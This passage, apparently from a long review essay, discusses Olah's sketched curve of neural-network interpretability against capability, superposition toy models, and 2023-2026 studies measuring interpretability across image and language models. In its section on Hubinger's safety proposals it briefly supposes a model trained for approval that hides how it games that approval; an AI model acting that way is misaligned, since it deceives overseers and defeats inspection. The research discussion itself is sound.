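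His series can't separate the explanations, because the models differ in width (the number of neurons per layer), data and task. The table shows what each explanation seems to imply if only one of these changes. Olah described each explanation in a sentence or two, so these implications are inferences.

| Explanation | Wider network | More or richer data | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models can't express the right concepts | Clearer, once the network can express them | Little change | Clear even in a tiny network if the right concepts are simple |
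| Overfitting | Can go either way | Clearer | Clearer if memorising doesn't help |
| Superposition | Clearer only when neurons are no longer scarce | Can get worse if the data contain more rare features | Worse if the useful features are rarer |
| Overfitting that causes superposition | Can go either way | Features replace memorised examples, but neurons may stay muddled | Worse if the task rewards memorising |
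| Other interactions | Depends on data and task | Depends on width and task | Depends on width and data |
| Peculiarities of vision | A valley in image models only | A valley in image models only | No valley outside vision |

### Missing concepts and overfitting

Nanda's objection weakens the graph more than it weakens the original explanation, that weak models lack the right concepts. A tiny network can express exactly what modular addition requires, because adding by rotation takes only one layer. Capacity relative to the task is what matters, but the graph can't show it because its horizontal axis measures only strength. The CoinRun agents are a bigger problem for the explanation, because they all had the same capacity, yet their features were muddled or clear depending on the data.

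A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones as a result. Olah suggested that ImageNet models may be easier to understand than digit classifiers because ImageNet is harder and leads to less extreme overfitting. If so, more data should help even if the network stays the same. The effect of extra width is harder to predict, because a wider network can memorise more but can also benefit from double descent. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect in networks with far more parameters than data.

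The modular addition network shows that a model can change from memorising to a clean method without any change in width, data or task. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network first memorises its training sums while the rotation method develops alongside. For a while, the memorised answers interfere with that method like noise. Once training has removed enough of them, accuracy on new sums suddenly jumps, which researchers call grokking.

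If overfitting were the whole problem, larger datasets might solve it for vision models. But language models ought to memorise some things. Olah gave the US constitution, Shakespeare and the Bible as examples, and he worried that memorising might be too messy for people ever to understand.

### Superposition in numbers

Olah also considered that the concepts might be fine in every model and that the stronger image models simply have less superposition. He had recently studied superposition with Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They made up the features themselves, so they knew what the network ought to contain. Each feature is absent from most inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h, then restore the original:

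h = Wx

restored x = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

In the smallest case, there are two features and the network can store only one number. It can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the network restores both correctly. If only x₂ is present, at 0.5, h is −0.5 and the network again restores both correctly. If both are present at those strengths, h is 0.3 and the network restores them as 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.5.

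It could instead store x₁ perfectly and always guess the average for x₂. If both features matter equally and each is present with probability p, the average squared errors are:

storing one feature: p/3 − p²/4

storing both: p²/3

Storing one feature gives a lower error than storing both when both are always present (0.083 against 0.333), but storing both is better when each is present 10% of the time (0.003 against 0.031). Superposition, which stores both, becomes better once the probability p that each feature is present falls below 4/7, and its advantage keeps growing as the features get rarer.

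Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in a network that had five features to store and only two numbers to store them in. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to the graph. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and changed only how often the features occurred. When every feature was always present, each neuron handled one feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The network's size and the calculation stayed the same, so the neurons became unreadable only because the features were rare. Confused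 abstractions can't explain the result, since the features were as simple as possible.

When there were many more features than dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions also doubled the number of features the network stored, so a wider network still stored as many features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition by penalising activations during training, but the network then made larger errors. This trade-off runs counter to the rising part of Olah's graph, where models become more interpretable as they become more capable.

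These were toy models, and their creators said it was very unclear how much of what they found applied to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later found, also in toy models, that the amount of superposition also depends on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. If real networks behave like this, two equally capable models could differ in how readable their neurons are because their engineers chose different weight decay settings.

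### Memorised examples in superposition

Olah's fourth explanation combines the previous two. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, published on 5 January 2023, tested it in a toy model. Henighan and colleagues used 10,000 features, each present in one input in 1,000, and usually let the network represent each input with only two numbers. This time they limited the number of training examples.

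With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction, and these directions formed a regular polygon. The directions of the features looked randomly scattered. With many examples, the network stored about five features in a pentagon and largely left out the rest. In between, the arrangement was messy, and errors on new inputs rose before they fell.

Memorising suits superposition because a detector for one example is active only on that example, so it is as rare as a feature can be. Olah saw this as good news, because something that had looked horribly messy turned out to be simple when viewed the right way.

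Two outside researchers repeated the work. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, though at different dataset sizes, and noticed that general features appeared when each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training data. Marius Hobbhahn reproduced most of the findings with fewer features and in several other settings. Jermyn also repeated a single example five times among 30,000, and the network stored it alongside four general features, in place of a fifth. A language model trained on the same Bible verse many times might do something similar, in which case memorised text and general knowledge would share neurons.

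More data made the toy model store features instead of examples, but the features were still in superposition. If real networks behave the same way, a larger dataset could greatly improve a model without making its individual neurons easier to interpret.

In January 2024, Anthropic reported a test on models near the bottom of Olah's series, digit classifiers with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The team used dictionary learning, which looks for more directions in a network's activations than there are neurons, with only a few active at a time. Many of the resulting features matched a single digit, often drawn in one particular way, and raised the score for that digit. This makes sense if the network stores many templates in superposition, since each image can match only one template and the templates therefore rarely interfere.

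To reconstruct the activations accurately, Olah's team needed either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once. They couldn't tell whether they had found the network's real features or just groups of similar images. They also left open the possibility that small models are odd in some way and lack crisp abstractions. So for the image models that inspired the valley, the team could not yet choose between superposition and the original explanation.

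### Interactions and the peculiarities of vision

Olah also allowed for other interactions. For example, a weak model might rely on many strange heuristics and store them in superposition. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to vary at least two things together, perhaps by training wide and narrow networks on both rich and poor data. An appeal to interactions can fit any result unless someone names the specific interaction beforehand.

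Finally, the pattern might be specific to vision, or even to the models Olah studied. This explanation is the closest to Nanda's view. A commenter who had also found a small modular addition model very clean suggested that numbers and words may lend themselves to clean, logical methods because they are input as distinct symbols, while an image model has to use many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

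The later work on modular addition gives this some support. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks with one layer of neurons and no attention also learn to add using waves, though with many more frequencies than transformers use. These networks are similar in structure to the digit classifier with one hidden layer, which nobody had managed to explain, so the transformer design is probably not the main reason the modular addition networks are readable. It is harder to tell whether the reason is their symbolic input or the exact rule that addition follows, because this task has both.

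### A curve built on missing capacity

Olah thought superposition was "really the driving force" in language models, because their features seem to be much rarer than those of vision models. In another comment, he guessed that these models have features for particular people, street intersections and restaurants, many of which occur in fewer than one token in 10 million. At that frequency, storing both features in the two-feature example reduces the error by a factor of about 10 million, so training a network to predict text would strongly favor superposition.

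On this account, a language model could become stronger by learning more rare facts while its neurons became harder to read, even if all its concepts were perfectly clear. Muddled neurons in the valley would therefore no longer be a sign that a model lacks the right concepts.

That would also explain Nanda's observation. Olah thought many models trained on toy tasks have so much spare capacity that they may not need superposition. A language model trained on ordinary text has far more to store. Interpretability would then fall as soon as models move beyond toy tasks, and would not necessarily rise later.

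The curve could still rise if neurons became plentiful enough. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token and can therefore have more of them. Better tools could also separate the features after training, although this was still far from complete in large models. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that the best reconstruction he knew of, which used 16 million features for GPT-4, had about a tenth of the original model's performance.

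Neither of these routes depends on human performance. If superposition is the main obstacle, the point where language models become easier to understand depends on how many neurons they have and how good the interpretability tools are, so there is no particular reason to expect a peak where models match people. The final decline into alien abstractions would be a separate problem, because superposition affects how a model stores its concepts and not whether people share them.

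## Measurements of interpretability across model sizes, 2023 to 2026

Olah ranked image models by impression, and choosing between his six explanations for the ranking required measuring many models in the same way. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the most direct test so far in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, and found that neither larger models nor models trained on more data were easier to understand. They had two reasons to think such models might be. A larger model has more units to spare, so it needs less superposition. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on more humanlike concepts.

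### Matching photographs to a unit

Zimmermann and his co-authors chose nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The models also differ in depth, width, design and training data. Two were trained on 400 million captioned pictures instead of about a million ImageNet photographs. The team drew 84 units at random from each model. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel.

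In each trial, a participant saw two photographs in the middle of the screen, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Nine pictures that activate the unit strongly were on one side, and nine that activate it weakly were on the other. The participant chose which of the two photographs belonged with the strongly activating set, without having to name what the unit detects. Random guessing would be right half the time.

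Each participant completed 40 trials, plus some practice trials and a few very easy ones to catch people who weren't paying attention. About 30 people judged each unit. The team recruited more than 1,900 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and collected 133,310 responses on 767 units. Of those responses, 76,000 passed all the quality checks. The data collection cost about $12,000.

When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, including 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. None of the eight newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, were slightly harder. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, with one guess per picture, ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to interpret.

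Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with optimised images produced by feature visualization. These images helped less than real photographs for every model tested, and with them the scores did fall as accuracy rose. Earlier researchers had tuned the technique to GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues searched for new settings for each unit. They couldn't revisit every design choice, so some of GoogLeNet's advantage may remain. Olah had relied heavily on such images when he formed his impressions.

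A score of 80% also overstates how well people could predict a unit's ordinary behaviour, because the two photographs in each trial came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two of the models, the team tried less extreme photographs, such as one that still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of ImageNet does. The scores dropped sharply, and with optimised pictures they fell almost to the level of guessing.

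### A plateau or a decline?

The implications for Olah's graph depend on where the nine models belong on it. If capability is measured by accuracy on ImageNet, GoogLeNet sits just before the peak and the most accurate of the nine are probably past it. The graph then predicts a small rise followed by a fall, which could easily look like a flat line in a study of this size. If capability is measured by general ability, all nine belong far to the left and interpretability should have risen. The study counts against the graph on this second reading, which is the one evhub needed for conclusions about AGI.

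The study can't test the step from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, because its series of models starts with GoogLeNet. It is also too small to distinguish a plateau from a gentle decline. In the team's pilot, the standard deviation of the scores was about 15 percentage points. With 84 units per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is then about 2.3 points, so the study could easily miss a real difference of three or four points. The team planned the study to detect differences of about 10 points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice.

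A summary of their research group's work, *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), similarly describes single units as no easier to interpret in larger models, and possibly harder.

The last limitation is the choice of single units, because superposition can make a neuron uninterpretable even when the model's features are clear. Zimmermann and his co-authors acknowledged this, but argued that single units can't be entirely the wrong thing to study, because participants did much better than chance.

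### Replacing the participants with software

Human judgements are too expensive for a comparison of hundreds of models. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two photographs in a trial, they calculated a margin:

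margin = average similarity to the strongly activating pictures − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

The right photograph should have the larger margin. Suppose it scores 0.60 against the first set and 0.40 against the second, while the wrong photograph scores 0.45 and 0.50. The margins are 0.20 and −0.05, so the software favours the right one. A formula then turns the gap between the margins into a probability of choosing correctly:

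probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × gap))

The constant k sets how confident the software is, and the team fitted it to a small sample of the human data. A unit's score is its average probability over 20 trials.

The software's scores for single units had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Because the human scores are noisy, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. The team also used the software to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then gave them to 236 new participants. As predicted, the participants found the "easy" units easier than random ones and the "hard" units harder.

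The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate models tended to score lower, which favours a decline in interpretability over a plateau. The correlation was about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation.

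An earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), marks the nine models from the human study on the chart of all 835 models.

| Place among the nine | Model | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GoogLeNet | The oldest and smallest model |
| 2 | Clip ResNet-50 | A ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned pictures |
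| 3 | ResNet-50 | More layers |
| 4 | WideResNet-50 | More channels per layer |
| 5 | Robust ResNet-50 | Training that resists deliberately misleading images |
| 6 | DenseNet-201 | Many more layers |
| 7 | ViT-B/32 | A transformer design |
| 8 | ConvNeXt-B | A recent convolutional design with 89 million parameters |
| 9 | Clip ViT-B/32 | A ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million captioned pictures |

Training on captioned pictures moved the ResNet up one place and the transformer down two, so these results give no evidence that more data helps in general. The order also conflicts with *Network Dissection*, where a ResNet had more unique detectors than GoogLeNet. *Network Dissection* counted the different named concepts a network detects, whereas this study measures how predictable an average unit is, so a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

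Most of the difference between models comes from their least interpretable units. The most interpretable units score about 0.95 in nearly all the models, while some models have a separate cluster of units that score close to chance. A minority of unreadable units looks more like superposition than like all of a strong model's concepts gradually becoming alien, which would be expected to make the best units harder to interpret too. The follow-up also found that wider layers tend to be more interpretable than narrow ones. This too looks like superposition, although width may go together with other things, such as a layer's position in the network.

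Accuracy alone doesn't easily explain why GoogLeNet ranked first, because some less accurate models scored lower on interpretability. Something else about its design or training must make it easier to interpret. The least accurate models in the comparison classify about 60% of pictures correctly on the first guess, roughly the same as AlexNet, so the valley in Olah's curve and most of the climb out of it remain untested.

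### Two measured rises and falls

One curve in the follow-up rises and then falls. The team trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training pictures) and measured how interpretable its units were after each epoch. The average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training, while accuracy kept improving.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for the colour blue, since a blue picture is more likely to show a fish. People understand these immediately, but more complex detectors replace them later in training. This would explain the fall in interpretability without appealing to alien concepts, and it puts the peak at a point where the network is still a poor classifier. There is also no valley before the peak, since interpretability rises from the start of training.

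In *Network Dissection*, by contrast, a single AlexNet gained object detectors throughout its training. The two results are compatible. A detector for blue scores well here because it is easy to predict, but it adds nothing to a count of object detectors.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, had already measured a rise and fall across hundreds of networks, and they called it an "inverse-U". They used a collection of small image patches, each with two distorted copies. One copy might be blurred and the other noisy, and people had said which looked closer to the original. Kumar and colleagues checked whether a network's activations agreed. For two images, they calculated the distance

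d = squared difference between the two sets of activations, averaged over positions and added up over several layers

The copy with the smaller distance counts as the network's choice. If 80% of people preferred that copy, the network scores 0.8 for the patch; had it chosen the other, it would score 0.2. Its perceptual score is the average over all patches, times 100. People score only 73.9 because they often disagree with one another, and an untrained network scores 64.3.

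| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet, one guess | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | between 20% and 40% | 69.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 68.5 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 66.3% | 67.2 |

The accuracies are low partly because the images were only 64 by 64 pixels. ResNets with fewer than six layers did worse than ResNet-6 on both measures, which gives the rising side of the curve. Kumar and colleagues also varied width, training time and several other settings, for a total of 722 networks. Most of these variations produced the same shape. Networks with 20% to 40% accuracy scored best, so this curve peaks far below human performance.

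Its vertical axis also measures a different quantity from Olah's. The perceptual score measures whether the distances a network assigns between images agree with people's judgements of similarity, and calculating it doesn't require understanding any individual neuron. The rotation that removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors in *Network Dissection* would leave these distances almost unchanged, because rotating a set of points doesn't alter how far apart they are, and the normalisation that Kumar and colleagues apply first doesn't affect this. The distortions, such as blur and compression, also affect very fine details, while Olah was talking about concepts like dogs and wheels.

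A later study tested whether networks with a human sense of similarity also have human concepts, which might make them easier to understand. It found that this holds only for broad categories.

### A shortcut in the matching task

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, began with a suspected flaw in the matching task, that people could choose correctly without understanding the unit. In one of their examples, the weakly activating pictures suggest that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can rule out the photograph that matches those pictures and choose correctly without knowing what the unit does detect.

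To test how much this shortcut matters, Colin and colleagues replaced the nine strongly activating pictures with pictures from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants who relied on understanding the unit should then have dropped to 50%. Participants actually scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, so the shortcut works better on ResNet-50.

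The new baselines are enough to reverse a ranking. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer is 27 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50 only 23 points above its own. Both the original gap and the new one are too small to mean much. However, a large part of the evidence for a decline consists of gaps of a few points between convolutional networks and transformers, and the shortcut could account for some of them.

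The automated comparison has the same weakness, because its margin includes a photograph's similarity to the weakly activating pictures, which lets the software succeed by elimination. Its scores closely matched the human scores, which suggests that they reflect the same shortcut. Colin and colleagues tested only two models, and we don't know how the other 833 would rank if their scores were corrected.

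### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that could not be solved by eliminating a wrong answer. They also studied features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction tends to stand for one thing, even where the neurons are polysemantic.

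They trained one autoencoder for each of six vision transformers. For most of the models, the autoencoder produced 7,680 features, ten times the number of neurons, with 38 active at once. To choose comparable features, they used the same 559 pictures for every model and selected the three features that mattered most to the model's answer on each picture.

For each feature, participants first saw nine photographs with heat maps and one optimised picture, showing what activates it. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where the feature should appear. In the other, they described the feature in a few words. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

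A click's score depends on how the feature's activation at that spot compares with its activation over the rest of the picture. A spot with average activation scores 50, and the strongest spot scores 100. If the average activation is higher than that of 60% of the pixels, a click on a spot stronger than 90% of them is three quarters of the way from average to the top, so it scores 87.5. This adjustment keeps the scale fair between features that activate on a small spot and features that cover half the picture.

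For the descriptions, the team measured how similar different people's answers were, on a scale where identical meanings score close to 1.

| Model | How it learned | Typical score for clicks | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
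| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The last four are foundation models, which are trained on very large, general datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. All four are better classifiers than ViT-B, which is about the same size, but they were harder to interpret.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their interpretability scores and performance on three kinds of task, and concluded that capability and interpretability are unrelated. I would draw a weaker conclusion, because with six models only a correlation of about 0.8 or more counts as significant.

 

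The correlations with image classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. These results are consistent with a moderate decline, but the study is too small to confirm or rule one out.

The two models trained on labelled pictures show the opposite pattern. People found features easier to locate in ViT-B than in ViT-S, which has the same basic design but about a quarter as many parameters. This fits the rising part of Olah's graph, but it is the study's only comparison of sizes within one family, and almost all the other models are the size of ViT-B.

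Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people, which would place the models on the graph's final slope. Their results also offer a simpler explanation, that features are harder to interpret when they are spread across an image. The best predictor of interpretability was how tightly a feature's activation was concentrated in one part of the image, with a correlation of 0.91 for the clicks. A feature that covers half a scene gives people little to point at, whether or not the concept is strange. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2.

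The team also checked whether models that judge similarity as people do are easier to interpret. These models mostly were when the judgments concerned broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, with a correlation of 0.84 for the clicks on one of two datasets. For fine visual differences, the team found no significant link. The result for broad categories supports Olah's idea that human concepts make a model readable. The lack of a link for fine differences weakens the case for treating Kumar and colleagues' curve as a version of his graph, because their score depends on fine details.

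Participants felt surest about DINOv2, even though they located and described its features least consistently. Olah's original ranking rested on how understandable the models seemed to an expert, so this mismatch is a reason to treat his ranking with some caution.

### Neurons and features in language models

The best-known comparison across language model sizes concerns single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of smaller models. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. Given only this explanation, it then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score reflects how closely the predictions follow the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

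OpenAI used a language model to explain all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, and most of the explanations scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class, that the scores fell steeply as the model being explained grew. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, suggests that later layers may be harder to explain.

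GPT-2 was far from human ability, so this result would most naturally fit the descent into the valley on Olah's graph, though it fits a steady decline just as well.

The scores also depend on the explainer. They improved when a stronger model wrote the explanations and when GPT-4 revised its explanations after looking for counterexamples, but human explanations still scored better. A short explanation of a neuron that responds to five unrelated things will score badly even if all five are clear, so falling scores may only show that larger models have more polysemantic neurons. Changing the studied model's activation function also raised its scores, which suggests that engineers can alter this kind of interpretability without changing a model's size.

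More encouraging evidence came in 2025, when Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. These led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

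This is close to the test proposed on LessWrong in 2022, that a larger model should have one concept for "cheese" and "fromage" where a smaller one has two. It supports the idea that stronger models form more general concepts, as they should on the way out of the valley. But it compares only two models, and sharing features across languages is an indirect measure of interpretability, since a feature could be active in three languages and still be hard to understand.

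As language models grow, their neurons seem to become harder to explain while at least some of their features become more general. Superposition would allow both to happen at once.

### How the answer depends on the tool

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers now automate the analysis of neurons, sparse-autoencoder features and circuits. A comparison of model sizes can give different results for each of the three.

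Even sparse autoencoders don't give a neutral measure of interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues tried two kinds on a vision model and found that the resulting features were not systematically easier to interpret than the model's original units. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each of their models from a different random start. For DINOv2, 84% of the original features had a close match in the second set, but for CLIP only 50% did. Keeping only the matched features changed the models' scores by at most 3.3 points, so the general ranking held, but about half of CLIP's features partly reflect chance in how the autoencoder was trained.

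An autoencoder also leaves out some of what a layer contains. The one for ViT-B, the easiest model to interpret, captured 72% of the variance in the layer's activations, while the one for SigLIP captured 90%. Colin and colleagues found that such differences don't explain their interpretability ranking, since ViT-S and ViT-B have almost the same figure but quite different scores. The figure still matters for estimating how much of a model people understand.

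Circuits are the closest of the three to a full explanation, but none of these studies measures how much of a model's circuitry people can understand at different sizes. The Claude comparison counts features that take part in circuits, which is much easier. There is still no curve for the whole-model understanding Olah hoped for, so his sketch cannot yet be compared with one.

The table lists the main measurements. For the image models, the third column shows what each study plots on the vertical axis, and the fourth is based on the assumption that the horizontal axis is accuracy on ImageNet.

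| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Part of the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Design and training of 722 image classifiers | Agreement with people about small distortions | None directly, because the vertical axis differs | Rise and fall, with the peak at 20% to 40% accuracy |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, human study | Nine image models | Matching photographs to single units | Around the peak and beyond | About 80% for all, none better than GoogLeNet |
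| Zimmermann and colleagues, automated study | 835 image models | The same task, done by software | From about AlexNet's level to beyond the peak | Lower scores for more accurate models, GoogLeNet first |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, training run | One ResNet-50 over 100 epochs | The same automated score | The rise and the fall, within one model | Sharp rise in the first epoch, then a decline |
| Colin and colleagues | Six vision transformers | Locating and describing features | Around the peak and beyond | Foundation models below ViT-B, no significant link with capability |
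| Bills and colleagues | Size of the language model under study | How well short explanations predict neurons | Either descent | Lower scores for larger models |
| Anthropic | A smaller model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Share of features common to several languages | The climb out of the valley, indirectly | More than twice the share in the larger model |

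## How other writers turned the sketch into a forecast, 2020 to 2026

Olah based his curve on a handful of image models. Other writers have since used it to predict how well people will understand language models, AGI and systems beyond human ability. evhub started this in 2019 by drawing conclusions about AGI from the curve, but did not use it in a long survey of safety plans seven months later.

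*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses each plan on whether its training goal is a good one, whether the trained model would pursue that goal, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones. Most of the plans depend on people looking inside a model. The paper doesn't include the graph, and it cites the 2019 post only for microscope AI and for the "mulligan", the chance to throw away a model that fails inspection and start again.

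Hubinger treated a model's transparency as something that training can change, rather than tying it to the model's strength. A model trained to win a person's approval might hide how it games that approval, while one that has to give a person useful information might become easier to follow.

### Why human concepts?

The graph appeared again in 2021, in an essay by a trainee whom Hubinger was mentoring. The essay was mainly about the natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a short summary of something complicated that keeps only what matters for predicting the rest of the world. His hypothesis is that which summaries are useful depends mostly on the world, so very different learners will converge on roughly the same ones. If so, a neural network that gets good at prediction should learn concepts such as "tree"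 for the same reason people did.

More formally, let X be the full state of some object and Y anything far away from it. The summary f(X) is a good one if, for every such Y,

probability of Y given X = probability of Y given f(X)

For a gear, X includes the position of every atom. The rest of the machine responds only to how far the gear has turned, so f(X) is a single angle. An astronomer can likewise treat a star as a point with a certain mass, and the same summary works for every distant planet.

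In the original explanation of the curve, evhub wrote that stronger models get closer to the right concepts but did not explain why those concepts should be human ones. Wentworth's hypothesis supplies a reason, which is that people and networks are looking for the same useful summaries and people started much earlier. A network should then become easier to understand as it improves and finds the summaries people already use.

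The trainee treated the shape of the curve as evidence about the hypothesis. Any bump would suggest the hypothesis was at least partly true, because models' concepts would be getting more human as the models got stronger. If a very strong version were true, interpretability might never fall after the peak, since human concepts would already be the best available. The trainee thought this unlikely, especially for tasks where people have little experience.

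The hypothesis explains the curve's rise better than its later fall. If useful concepts don't depend on the learner, it is unclear why a model should abandon them once it passes human level. One reader suggested that a better approximation may use very different concepts, as quantum mechanics does compared with classical mechanics. A system that knows about as much as people would then use about the same approximations as they do, and a system that knows more would replace them with better ones.

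That revision is sensible, but it makes the peak in interpretability depend much more on what a model has learned about the world than on how capable it is. A model trained only on protein sequences need not develop human concepts at any level of capability.

Wentworth expected the curve to slope down gently for a long way past the peak. He thought that an AI's unfamiliar concepts would still be of a kind that people can use, at least until hardware becomes large enough to hold some concepts that are too large for a human mind to hold. He gave a probability of about 70%, and later at least 85%, to one part of the hypothesis: that many kinds of predictive system will contain simple representations of the things people care about. He was less sure that they would represent human values themselves in a simple way. These are personal judgements, and they give little indication of how hard it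 would be to find such representations in a particular network.

### One road or an open plain

In 2019, a commenter discussing Rohin Shah's similar prediction had already challenged the assumption behind these forecasts, that concepts lie on a single scale from worse to better. On such a scale, a system that improves from below human level to above it must pass through human concepts. But concepts can differ in many respects at once, so a system might match people's predictions using concepts nothing like theirs.

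Others replied that trees form such an obvious cluster in the world that even aliens would notice them. The commenter largely accepted this for trees but not for "betrayal", a concept that depends on how human minds work. Shah's side answered that any AI that has to deal with people would probably need that concept too.

They also disagreed about what image classifiers showed. These models roughly matched people's accuracy on ImageNet but got different pictures wrong than people did, which suggests that they classified pictures in a different way. The other side replied that the models' simple features, such as edges and curves, are quite human, while their stranger high-level features are bad concepts that are good enough for a narrow test.

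The commenter proposed testing whether concepts lie on one scale by comparing a weak network's mistakes with a small child's. If concepts do lie on one scale, the two should make the same sort of mistakes. If the network makes mistakes that no child makes, there are several routes to the same level of performance, and a model may never come near the crisp region of the graph. This test is better than most in the debate because it compares kinds of error and doesn't require placing a model on the horizontal axis.

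### A valley with room for everything

The 2021 essay also had to address networks that plainly don't use human concepts. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had shown that image classifiers rely heavily on texture. A typical network classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people go by the shape and call it a cat.

The trainee attributed this to the valley of confused abstractions. People evolved among moving, solid objects, and a still photograph leaves out much of what makes shape important, so networks that learn from video should rely more on shape. Someone could test that prediction without settling anything else about the graph.

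But the texture bias comes from the training pictures, not from weakness in the network. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the pictures in the styles of many different artworks, so that texture no longer helped. A network of the same design trained on them learned to go by shape, a more human concept that ordinary photographs hadn't required.

The trainee also put adversarial examples in the valley. These are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered a picture of, say, a dog until a network classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and trained a new network entirely on pictures like this. The new network was fairly good at recognising unaltered pictures of cats.

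The invisible patterns help predict what is in a picture, so a network that uses them isn't confused. By the graph's definitions they look more like alien abstractions, though the model is far below human ability. The trainee accepted that the data, not a weakness in the model, were responsible, but kept the example in the valley. The trainee also put polysemantic neurons there, as a possible effect of the model having too little capacity.

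By this point the valley included networks that have too little capacity, learn from the wrong data, pack several features into one neuron, or use patterns people can't see. Almost any unreadable network fits one of those descriptions. The natural abstraction hypothesis may still be true, but someone who assigns every awkward result to the valley can't use those results to test it.

Another optimistic argument from 2021 did not use the graph. Its author pointed out that in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner used crude electrodes and no computer to find places in a rat's brain where an electric current acts as a reward. Since evolution had not selected brains for readability, the author concluded that capable and readable systems must be fairly easy to find, and that engineers who aimed for readability could do better than evolution. The author also suspected that larger networks are more readable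 because each concept can have its own neuron.

A commenter distinguished useful clues from real understanding. Someone might be able to tell that the physicist Edward Witten is thinking about string theory without being able to follow his thinking. The electrode results are clues and don't show that anyone could read a whole brain. They also concern what designers could achieve, whereas Olah's graph concerns what happens to interpretability as ordinary models get stronger.

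### Dogs, quarks and pawns

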